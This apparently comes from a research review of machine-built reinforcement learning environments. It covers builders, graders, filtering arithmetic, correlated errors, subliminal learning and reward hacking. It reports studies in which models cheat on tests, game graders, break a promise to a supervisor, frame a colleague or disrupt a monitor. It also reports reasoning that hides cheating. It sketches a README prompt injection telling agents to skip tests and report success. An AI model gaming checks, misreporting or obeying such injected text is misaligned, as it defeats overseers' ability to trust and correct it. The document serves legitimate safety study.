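| Chosen once at random | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The original, untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model under training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
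| The model under training, with full details of the training algorithm | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The model under training chose better settings than the original model, which at first dropped all the larger grids. The trained model kept every size but used the largest grid, which it rarely solved, for only 5% of the puzzles and later 3%. It concentrated on sizes just below the largest.

Giving the model more information didn't always help. When it also received the reward formula and other details of the training algorithm, it chose settings that performed worse than random ones. In another variant, it received its own earlier explanation of its choices and followed that explanation instead of the new failure data.

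Chen and colleagues tested only one type of puzzle and compared the model with a single random choice of settings, so their results don't show that the model would beat a careful engineer. They also used the test results to pick the best set of information to give the model, which favours the version they chose.

### Rewriting tasks that are too easy or too hard

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing tasks and has a language model rewrite them. If the solver succeeds more than 80% of the time, the language model writes a harder version, and if it succeeds less than 20% of the time, an easier one. The language model uses a summary of the solver's mistakes to decide what to change. In one computer-use task where every attempt failed, it added tips about the two steps that had gone wrong. In a text game where the solver always succeeded, it replaced the object the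 solver had to find with a rarer one.

The system accepts a harder version of a task only if the solver's success rate is lower than on the original but still above 20%, and an easier version only if the rate is higher but still below 80%. Since the solver has to pass every accepted task at least once, this rule removes most impossible ones. To check this, the team gave accepted tasks to a much stronger model, which solved 94.2% to 96.7% of them at least once in 16 attempts. The grader may have passed a wrong solution on some of the tasks the stronger model never solved.

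Wang, Xie and colleagues also train a reward model, which judges each step of an attempt, and show that badly chosen difficulty harms it too. If the solver fails every attempt, the reward model trains only on steps from failed attempts and learns little about recognising good steps. In a household text game, adding task rewriting raised the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 52.4% to 56.4%. The solver's success rate rose from 55.6% to 60.2% on familiar types of task and from 61.8% to 63.6% on unfamiliar ones.

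Changing the goal of a computer-use task requires a new checking script, which is harder to write than a new instruction, so the team prepared alternative versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance. For the other 183, the system could only add or remove tips.

### How self-generated tasks collapse

Systems in which a model generates its own tasks often improve briefly and then stall or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, March 2026) describes several cases. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined. In another system, the proposer needed carefully tuned instructions to keep its tasks reasonable. Where the model also judged its own answers, some teams had to periodically bring in correct answers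 from outside, because the model could otherwise become confident in its own mistakes.

The SPADE paper describes work by Ivison (2026) in which a builder without outside material settled on a handful of nearly identical programs. Explicit rewards for diversity didn't solve the problem, because the builder learned to game them. Giving it documents from an outside source worked the longest.

If such a reward compares the wording of tasks, a builder can game it by setting the same puzzle in a hospital, a spaceship and a bakery. EvoEnv also rewards novelty, by comparing numerical representations of its environments, so the same problem could arise in a longer run. SPADE's Vendi score has the same weakness as a measure of variety, but the builder has no reason to exploit this because it isn't rewarded for raising the score.

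Unlike a reward, documents change what the builder reads before it writes a task. The builder can still ignore a document, but it gains nothing by writing tasks that only look varied.

### Conditions for lasting improvement

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-generated training keeps working only if each round contains more for the model to learn than the last. To define this, they consider how briefly a model of limited size and computing time can describe the training data X. The best description P minimises

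|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the description of the patterns in the data, and the other term is the average amount of information that remains unpredictable. They treat |P| for the best description as the amount that can be learned. Problems that return their input unchanged have a short description and leave nothing unexplained. Random noise has a short description too, but nearly everything in it remains unpredictable. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, with patterns that take a long description. The amount depends on the model, since data that looks random to a small model may contain patterns that a larger one can find.

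From this they derive three conditions:

- **The builder and grader must improve with the solver.** Setting and checking tasks is often easier than solving them, which lets a model train itself beyond its current level. If the builder and grader then stay the same, their tasks become too simple and their feedback too crude.
- **The model's capacity must grow.** It needs more parameters, more active parts or longer reasoning to absorb increasingly complex material.
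- **The system must look for information from outside.** A model that generates everything from its own weights is limited by what those weights contain.

SPADE partly meets the first condition by using one set of weights for both roles, so anything the solver learns is available to the builder. It is unclear whether sharing weights is the best way to do this, because R-Zero and a later system for tool use both did better with two separate models than with one. In SPADE, each game's grader is also part of the program the builder writes, so nothing outside the model checks whether graders improve along with the games.

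SPADE gets outside information from documents, but it samples them at random. Liu, Qi and colleagues want the model to search for sources that suit its current abilities. For example, a builder that detected the solver's weakness in chemistry could look for chemistry texts.

These experiments give the least support to the claim that capacity must grow. SPADE kept the model size and the limit on reasoning length fixed and still improved, reaching its best result at step 303 of 400. The run was too short to show whether the improvement would have continued or had reached the limit that the theory predicts.

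## Builders that lack knowledge or pursue the wrong target

SPADE's builder could write games about volcanoes and blood disorders without knowing much about either, because a game needs only a consistent set of rules. A builder meant to teach medicine or engineering also has to get the facts right and know which ones matter. If it lacks that knowledge, its environments may contain errors that its own checks don't detect. Even a builder with the necessary knowledge can pursue the wrong target, such as the number of environments it produces.

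### Whether a builder has to understand the field

People who write about automating AI research disagree on how much a builder has to know. Sceptics think nobody, human or AI, can set a good curriculum in a field they don't understand. They accept that an AI could learn the narrow skill of turning an expert's knowledge into an environment. But an expert also knows which lessons matter, and can tell when a solver has only learned to exploit a quirk in the environment. Sceptics doubt that this judgment carries over from one field to another. They make an exception for fields where a simple measure of success captures everything important.

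Optimists reply that posing a puzzle takes less expertise than solving it. Someone working through a textbook often notices a point that doesn't make sense yet. An AI could turn that point into a task, train on it, and then understand enough to notice the next one. This relies on answers being easier to check than to find, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as an everyday example. For many tasks, according to He, Weir and colleagues (2026), writing a program to check answers is easier than writing the answers. Their system, ReSyn, generates puzzles with such programs attached, and training on them improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

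A builder that knows nothing about file compression can still write a grader for it, because success is simple to measure. The grader compresses some files, restores them, compares every byte with the originals and records the compressed size. It would correctly score even a method nobody has invented yet, so the optimists are right about this case, which the sceptics already accept as an exception. But the builder needs to know to count the size of the restoring program too, or the solver can store the files inside that program and appear to compress them to nothing. Even with a perfect grader, choosing what to train on takes some experience. In the grid-puzzle experiment in *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model that had trained on the puzzles chose better settings than the original model.

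The treatment of back pain has no such measure. A builder reading a medical textbook may notice that doctors often advise against a scan, but not see why. Why they do so is a good question to pose. To score the answers, though, the builder has to know which patients are exceptions, such as those with signs of a spinal infection, and how serious it is to miss one. If the textbook lists the exceptions, the builder can hide the list and use it as the answer key. If it doesn't, the builder has to write the marking criteria from its own understanding. Agents in that position wrote the faulty graders that Yin and colleagues examined in VerifierBench, inventing conditions the task didn't contain.

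So the optimists' premise holds in both fields, but their loop also needs a score, and writing one for medicine takes expertise. Most of the successful experiments with self-built environments use games, puzzles or code, where the score is easy to write. They show that the loop can run for a while in such fields, but they provide little evidence about other fields.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more sceptical, arguing that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving at a skill they didn't yet understand. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) His examples include Dominion, a board game with plenty of strategy advice online, where a model trained on the advice learns to write plausible advice rather than to win. This is weak evidence against AI-built environments, because a builder could program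 the rules and score the solver on its wins. Reed's case is stronger for work such as running a company, where success depends on how customers and competitors respond. Nobody has that information until the company acts, so a simulated market can contain only the builder's guesses. AutoForge had a small version of this problem, because the model playing the customer caused many of the solver's apparent failures.

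### Why a filter cannot rescue a poor builder

A weak builder might still be useful if a filter removed its bad environments. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted environments that are valid is

vq / (vq + (1 − v)(1 − q))

where v is the share that were valid before filtering and q is the probability that the judge is right about any one of them. As an illustration, suppose a judge is right 79% of the time on both good and bad environments. That is close to the overall accuracy of SWE-Universe's quality judge, though nobody has published separate figures for its good and bad items.

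| Valid before filtering | Accepted by the judge | Valid among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 60% | 56% | 85% |
| 30% | 38% | 62% |
| 10% | 27% | 29% |

The judge's approval multiplies the odds that an environment is valid by 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, whatever the starting odds. If 60% of a builder's environments are valid, roughly one in seven of those the judge approves will still be bad. If only 30% are valid, more than one in three approved environments will be bad. The judge would have to be right 93% of the time to raise the weaker builder's share of valid environments to 85%.

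A second judgment would also work, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Keeping only the environments that pass both would raise the share of good ones from 30% to 86%, but would discard 38% of the good ones. If the second judge made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 62%, the same as after one judgment.

The table probably makes weak builders look better than they are, because it uses the same judge for every pool. A builder that misunderstands a field will write bad environments that look right to a judge with the same misunderstanding. Those environments have also passed the builder's own tests, so their remaining faults are less obvious.

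### When one model builds, grades and solves

Suppose a builder treats every fourth year as a leap year because it never learned that most century years are exceptions. For the date library, it writes a test that expects February 1900 to have 29 days, along with a reference solution that passes. The environment runs, and if the same model is the solver, most of its rollouts pass too, so the mistake isn't visible in the scores. If two of eight rollouts apply the exception and give the month 28 days, they fail. GRPO then gives each an advantage of −1.73, and training makes the model less likely to apply the right rule.

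A different model would catch this only if it didn't share the belief, and models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set of answers, from 349 models to questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

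Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. If a question has the wrong key, models that all answer it correctly count as sharing a mistake. But a similar pattern appears in forecasting, where the actual outcome determines the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might already have seen.

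The same problem limits voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't reveal which one.

Shared mistakes also distort grading, in a direction that depends on which model is stronger. Kim and colleagues had each model grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it passed wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones, because it failed right answers to questions it had got wrong. A builder that writes its own answer keys and stays the same while the solver improves would go from overrating the solver to underrating it, eventually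 penalising right answers to questions the builder gets wrong.

Using a different model as the checker still helps somewhat. Suppose the second judge in the filtering example passes 60% of the bad environments that fooled the first, where an independent judge would pass 21%. Together, the two judges would raise the share of good environments from 30% to 68%, compared with 62% for the first judge alone and 86% for two independent judges. A lab can measure the overlap in errors before choosing a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers to each question from each of two models, which makes 25 pairings. Its measure is the number of pairings in which both answers are wrong and identical, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. A low value means the checker's mistakes rarely coincide with the builder's,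 either because the models are rarely wrong together or because they go wrong in different ways.

Running code is a better check when the result comes from something the builder didn't write. Python's standard calendar library would show that the test for February 1900 is wrong, and so would the project's own fix if the programmer knew the rule. Running the builder's test on the builder's reference solution only shows that the two agree. AutoGym calculates its answers from the finished tables, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes about which rows to count.

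People who know the field can supply the missing independence, and a fairly small sample is enough to reveal a poor builder. If 62% of accepted environments are valid, a random sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within about 13 percentage points of that figure. People's labels also show how accurate the judge is, which makes it possible to estimate the valid share of a pool from the judge's acceptance rate. Under the same assumptions as before, if a judge is right 79% of the time and accepts 38% of a pool, about (0.38 − 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.21), or 30%, of the pool is valid. At that level, improving the builder or giving it better source material makes more sense than adding another filter.

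### Rewarding the number of accepted environments

A capable builder can also do harm if its reward is badly chosen. The simplest reward is one point for each environment that passes the checks. Suppose that in a day a builder can make either 10 careful environments, 9 of them valid, or 30 hasty ones, 6 of them valid. The same 79% judge would accept them as follows:

| Approach | Accepted, and so the reward | Valid among those | Bad among those |
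|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Hasty | 9.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The hasty approach earns a third more reward but produces a third fewer good environments. Deducting about half a point for each bad environment accepted would make the two approaches earn the same reward. But if people audit only one accepted environment in 20, they would have to deduct about 10 points for each bad one they found.

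This arithmetic uses invented numbers, and the evidence from real builders is mixed. Some of SWE-Universe's builders wrote scripts that searched the source text, because they were working only to satisfy the fail-to-pass condition. In SWE-smith, the method that produced the most accepted bugs also gave the worst training data. But in the SSR experiments, where it is hard to pass the checks with a worthless bug, a simple reward for passing worked almost as well as a more elaborate one. The number of accepted environments seems to be a tolerable reward when the checks are that strict, but a poor one when the check is a fallible judge.

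### Favouring work that is easy to score

Even when every environment is valid, the collection can misrepresent the work it is meant to teach. Suppose a builder tries to make equal numbers of environments from bug fixes and new features, and succeeds with 60% of the bug fixes and 20% of the features. Three-quarters of its environments will then be about fixing bugs. If it also earns a reward for each success, it has an incentive to stop attempting features.

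Existing pipelines already skew which tasks get built. SWE-Universe's pipeline dropped every pull request without recognisable tests, and MindForge's failures came mainly from pull requests that added features. Grading can also introduce a skew within each task, because the grader scores only what it can check. Reed cites a finding that repository maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

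How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on easily scored tasks carry over to other work, a question on which there is much more argument than evidence. Reed thinks they mostly don't. In his view, models become good at what they can practise, and coding is the easiest work to practise because code is itself text, whereas the web describes most other jobs but has no record of anyone doing them. He acknowledges that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises. *RLVE* takes the opposite view. It compares training on its 400 environments to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand, which is meant to develop reasoning even though a calculator would be faster and more reliable.

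SPADE's results fall between these positions. Training on games raised scores a lot on puzzles that resembled the games and a little on mathematics, science and programming. Some of the skill transferred, but these tests all have definite answers. To find out whether the skill also transfers to work without definite answers, researchers would need people to judge the solver's work in such a field before and after training.

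A lab can at least track the skew by recording which kinds of source material its builder fails on. It can then direct human effort to those kinds, so that the solver's practice isn't limited to material the builder can handle.

### False and hostile text on the web

A builder that works from web pages can copy their mistakes. If a page gives the wrong formula for converting a drug dose, the builder can write a question whose answer key is wrong. A check that the answer is faithful to the document, such as the one in *ARES*, won't catch the error, because the answer matches the page. A builder that knew the subject might notice it.

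A builder can also make a mistake that isn't in its source. An early version of Karten and colleagues' Pokémon card game, for example, followed another game's rules. Where a fact matters, a builder can look for a second source, but many web pages copy from one another, so two pages that agree may have the same origin.

Web data could also contain attacks on the builder, a risk inferred here from how builders work rather than from reported attacks. An attacker could put instructions for AI agents in a repository's README, such as telling them to skip the tests and report success. This is a prompt injection, text in an agent's source material that the agent treats as a command. An attacker could also hide harmful code in an installation script, since builders routinely run code that strangers wrote. Rebuilding an environment in a fresh container, as MindForge does, wouldn't help if the recipe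 runs that script again.

A subtler attacker could target the solver instead of the builder by publishing useful repositories whose tests pass only if the code sends data to a certain server or uses a certain insecure package. The fail-to-pass check would accept these repositories. SWE-Universe drew on 52,960 repositories, too many for anyone to read.

Such an attack has limits. GRPO can reinforce only what the solver already does in some rollouts, so if a test required something very odd, every rollout would fail and the solver would get no update from it. The attacker could avoid this by mentioning the odd requirement in the task description, but that would make the attack easier to detect. One repository among tens of thousands also has little influence unless its environments appear unusually often in training.

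The obvious defences are to run the builder without access to passwords or internal networks, to treat everything it reads as data rather than instructions, and to have a separate model look for tests that demand things the task doesn't need. Recording which sites each environment was built from also helps. If a site later turns out to be hostile, the lab can remove everything built from it, though it can't remove what a model has already learned.

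### Traits that pass from one model to another

A builder may also have unwanted traits, which it could pass on to the models trained in its environments. If it did so by writing marking schemes that reward flattery, for example, a person who read the schemes could notice. But experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning raise the possibility that traits also pass through material that seems unrelated to them.

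In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly misaligned behaviour. According to Nature Asia, the researchers considered it a limitation that they had mostly tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees.

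More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in text and had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess environment where the only way to win was to hack the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training and at most 7.3% for students trained on other teachers' numbers.

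In all these experiments, the student learned to imitate text that the teacher wrote, and both started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the shared base model matters because the teacher's bias shifts its choice of words or numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the same bias from that shift. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the effect. The training method matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model by adjusting a small set of added weights. Dubiński and colleagues found stronger transfer in several experiments when they limited LoRA to one type of layer.

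In reinforcement learning in an environment, the solver trains on its own outputs and only reads the builder's text. The builder influences the update through its choice of tasks and the scores. Two studies tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through judgments alone.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge model instructed to love cats, lions or pandas picked the best and worst. Training the student on those choices moved it towards the judge's animal, and training it on the reversed choices moved it away. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect, though results for pandas were weak throughout. The judge chose by comparing how likely each sequence was with and without the animal instruction, which isolates the bias much more cleanly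 than an ordinary grader would.

The study closest to an environment is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026). Students with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and Kim and Choi trained them using GRPO with groups of eight. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. The reward was the judge's full score, which measured how likely it found each list. Kim and Choi ran every experiment twice, with judges that preferred different animals, and compared the results.

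The student's preference moved towards the judge's in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The student's actual choice of animal changed in only two combinations, and chance could account for those. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the shift disappeared in both combinations they tested. They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the judge's preference in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two.

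None of the 46 combinations with a judge from another model family showed a reliable shift, and neither did any of the 16 with larger judges. Those judges' preferences also affected the scores, but they favoured different lists, which didn't shift this particular student.

A trait can therefore transfer through scores alone, at least weakly and between copies of a small model. This seems unlikely to carry over to most AI-built environments. The lists had no right answer, so the judge's preferences decided every ranking. When tests decide the score, a builder's hidden preference can affect it only by changing which solutions pass. The risk seems greatest where a model marks open-ended work and shares a base model with the solver, but nobody has yet tested that with a large model on realistic tasks. A system like SPADE uses one set of weights for both builder and solver, so the solver already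 has whatever traits the builder has. The concern there is that training might strengthen those traits over many rounds.

The imitation results apply more directly when environments are used to generate data for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate successful rollouts. One of Epoch AI's interviewees said that a well-designed environment is also a good way to generate such data, and SWE-Universe and ProgramGym both trained models this way. If the rollouts come from a model related to the one being trained, the conditions match those of the owl experiment, and keeping only correct solutions wouldn't remove a trait that shows up in how the solutions are written. Using rollouts from a different model family should prevent most of the transfer, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that both families make.

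## What models learn from flawed environments

A flawed environment can give a solver habits that neither it nor the builder had before. If a grader accepts wrong work, the solver may happen to find a way to get full marks without doing the task. Training makes that shortcut more common, and the solver may then use it, or something like it, on other tasks. Experimental results are fairly consistent about the early steps of this process and much less consistent about how far the habit spreads.

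### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose a gap in the date library's tests lets a solver pass without fixing the leap-year bug, and one of eight rollouts uses it. If six of the other seven fix the bug, the shortcut gets an advantage of +0.38. If the other seven all fail, it gets +2.65, seven times as much. The gap therefore does the most harm on tasks the solver can't otherwise do.

Overly strict graders are more dangerous than they look because they can train models to cheat. A grader that rejects every correct solution normally produces no update. But if it also has a gap that lets a shortcut pass, the shortcut becomes the only way to pass, and every update from that task rewards cheating.

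The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how quickly a behaviour spreads:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)), g is the gap in average advantage between rollouts with and without the behaviour, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Rare behaviours spread slowly at first because π(1 − π) is tiny. If g stays the same, going from 0.1% to 0.2% of rollouts takes about ten times as many batches as going from 1% to 2%. The Beam team fitted the constant on one run and compared the resulting predictions with 318 post-training runs. They found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequencies can change dramatically during training.

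Training can also spread a habit that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait tended to accompany good or bad actions. GRPO made the trait more common when it accompanied good actions and rarer when it accompanied bad ones. The trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start. By the same logic, if rollouts that exploit a gap also tend to contain reasoning about how to fool the grader, training reinforces that reasoning too, even though the grader scores only the code.

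### Anthropic's experiment

Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in other areas. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

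In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating in training could have the same effect. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which a model could cheat. They told the model about the cheats either in its prompt or through invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, added to its earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever a cheat worked.

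Six evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks measured the effect. In some, the model answers open-ended questions, including ones about its goals and its views on AI alignment. In others, it has a chance to disrupt a monitoring system, frame a colleague or accept an offer to copy itself elsewhere. The malign generalisation score is the average rate of misaligned responses. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned on these evaluations. The documents alone did not raise the score, which suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause.

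### The follow-up on open models

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly without Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They trained the models on competitive programming problems and left three ways to make the tests report success without solving the problem. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled.

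When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When only the invented documents described the cheats, both Olmo models learned to use them, but both GPT-OSS models did not. Harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%, made cheating more consistent. This would be expected under GRPO, which gives cheating a larger advantage when honest attempts fail.

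So cheating was easy to reproduce, but broad misalignment was patchier. These are the rates of misaligned responses for the models that learned from documents:

| Model | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
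| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

Most of the effect comes from one evaluation, and two runs of the same small model differ by 26 points on it. The reported averages also appear too low. They match the total score divided by six, but Golechha and colleagues used only four of Anthropic's six evaluations because they judged the other two unsuitable for open models. Dividing by four would raise the first figure from 12.8% to 19.3%. For comparison, they trained Olmo 32B directly on insecure code, as in the Evans experiment, and its average rose by about 4 points.

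Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control run. The small Olmo's first run had the highest average in the table, but its control had also become more misaligned, so cheating explains only part of that average. The invented documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its model. In a third setting that combined documents and prompts, all four models learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned.

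The follow-up also found an effect that Golechha and colleagues had not seen in the Anthropic paper. Many training recipes include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With a higher penalty, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. These models also showed less misalignment on the evaluations. Golechha and colleagues explored this in only two pairs of runs, so they don't claim that the penalty is the cause. If it is, this common penalty could hide cheating from anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

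### How far the habit travels

In August 2026, a second Anthropic study showed more clearly where the habit spreads in a large model. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model hacked and cheated across many graded tasks. When nothing suggested grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that they would grade its response and making a grader clearly visible.

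That boundary is somewhat reassuring for ordinary conversation, but less so for coding agents, because software projects are full of tests, automatic checks and reviewers' checklists. A model trained in thousands of environments may treat any of these as a grader.

Whether a model picks up a general tendency to cheat also depends on the model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader in *Investigating reward hacking*. It first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable grader's score and a secure grader's score grew five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

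EleutherAI then trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Most research on grader errors uses Qwen models, so its findings may not hold for other models.

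IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments with four deliberately flawed games. In one, a model had to answer questions and report whether its answers were right. When audits were rare, it learned to always claim they were right. Learning one exploit generally helped models use or discover others, and student models trained on a cheating teacher's outputs cheated more. The article gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large these effects were.

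### Doing what the grader wants

Besides specific tricks, a model can learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user or developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can repeat a learned trick without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

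A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model therefore look the same whenever the grader wants what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of invented documents claiming, for example, that graders reward double quotation marks in Python code while users prefer single ones. A second set claimed the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. The measure is

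R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is how often the code has feature f. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Both sets of documents mention both parties, so the model can't simply infer that users want whatever the grader wants. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

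The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They then applied it to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. Its preferences between the other parties barely changed, so it hadn't just become more responsive to instructions in general.

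The clearest example is an honesty evaluation in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

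The late version of the model could be very honest, but its honesty depended on what it predicted would earn reward. Before it read any of the invented documents, it broke the promise at close to the higher rate.

Learning to hack rewards had a similar effect. A version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to do this shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly shifted far less.

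All of the evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single model's run, that of o3, and the trend varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 in December, using published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it suggests that training against a grader doesn't automatically cause the rise.

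### Why more varied training could favour reward-seeking

Large collections of machine-built environments are attractive partly because they are varied, but that variety may also encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

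Suppose a lab trains a solver on a million rollouts. With 100 environments, the solver gets 10,000 rollouts in each, enough to learn a good routine for each one. With 100,000 environments, it gets only 10 in each, too few to learn a routine that works in just one environment. But it can practise guessing what the grader checks in all million rollouts, however many environments there are.

*Physics of RL* had already stated the conditions more exactly, using a toy model that divides rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that use a skill specific to the environment. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it scores better from the start, or if the solver gets better at it fast enough to catch up. As the number of environments grows, it tends to win even when it starts out very rare, as long as it gives some advantage on average and carries over between environments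 at least as well as the specific skills do.

Both conditions could fail. If the environments have accurate graders and clear instructions, thinking about the grader may give no advantage over thinking about the task. The toy model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help a solver that reasons about reward, which its author calls probably unrealistic. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Careful reading and sound debugging carry over widely too, so variety should also favour these skills, which a lab would want more of.

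What a solver learns from faulty machine-built environments may depend on how much the faults vary. If one builder writes every grader and makes the same mistake each time, a solver that finds the mistake can exploit it in all 100,000 environments. The solver will probably learn that specific trick, which the lab can remove by fixing one template. If each grader has a different fault, no single trick works across environments. That may be harmless, as it was with the leaky Python tests, where exploitation didn't grow over 800 steps. But the solver can then cheat everywhere only by working out each grader's weakness. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models showed little misalignment partly because three cheats are easy to memorise, and that a much larger variety would produce a more general habit.

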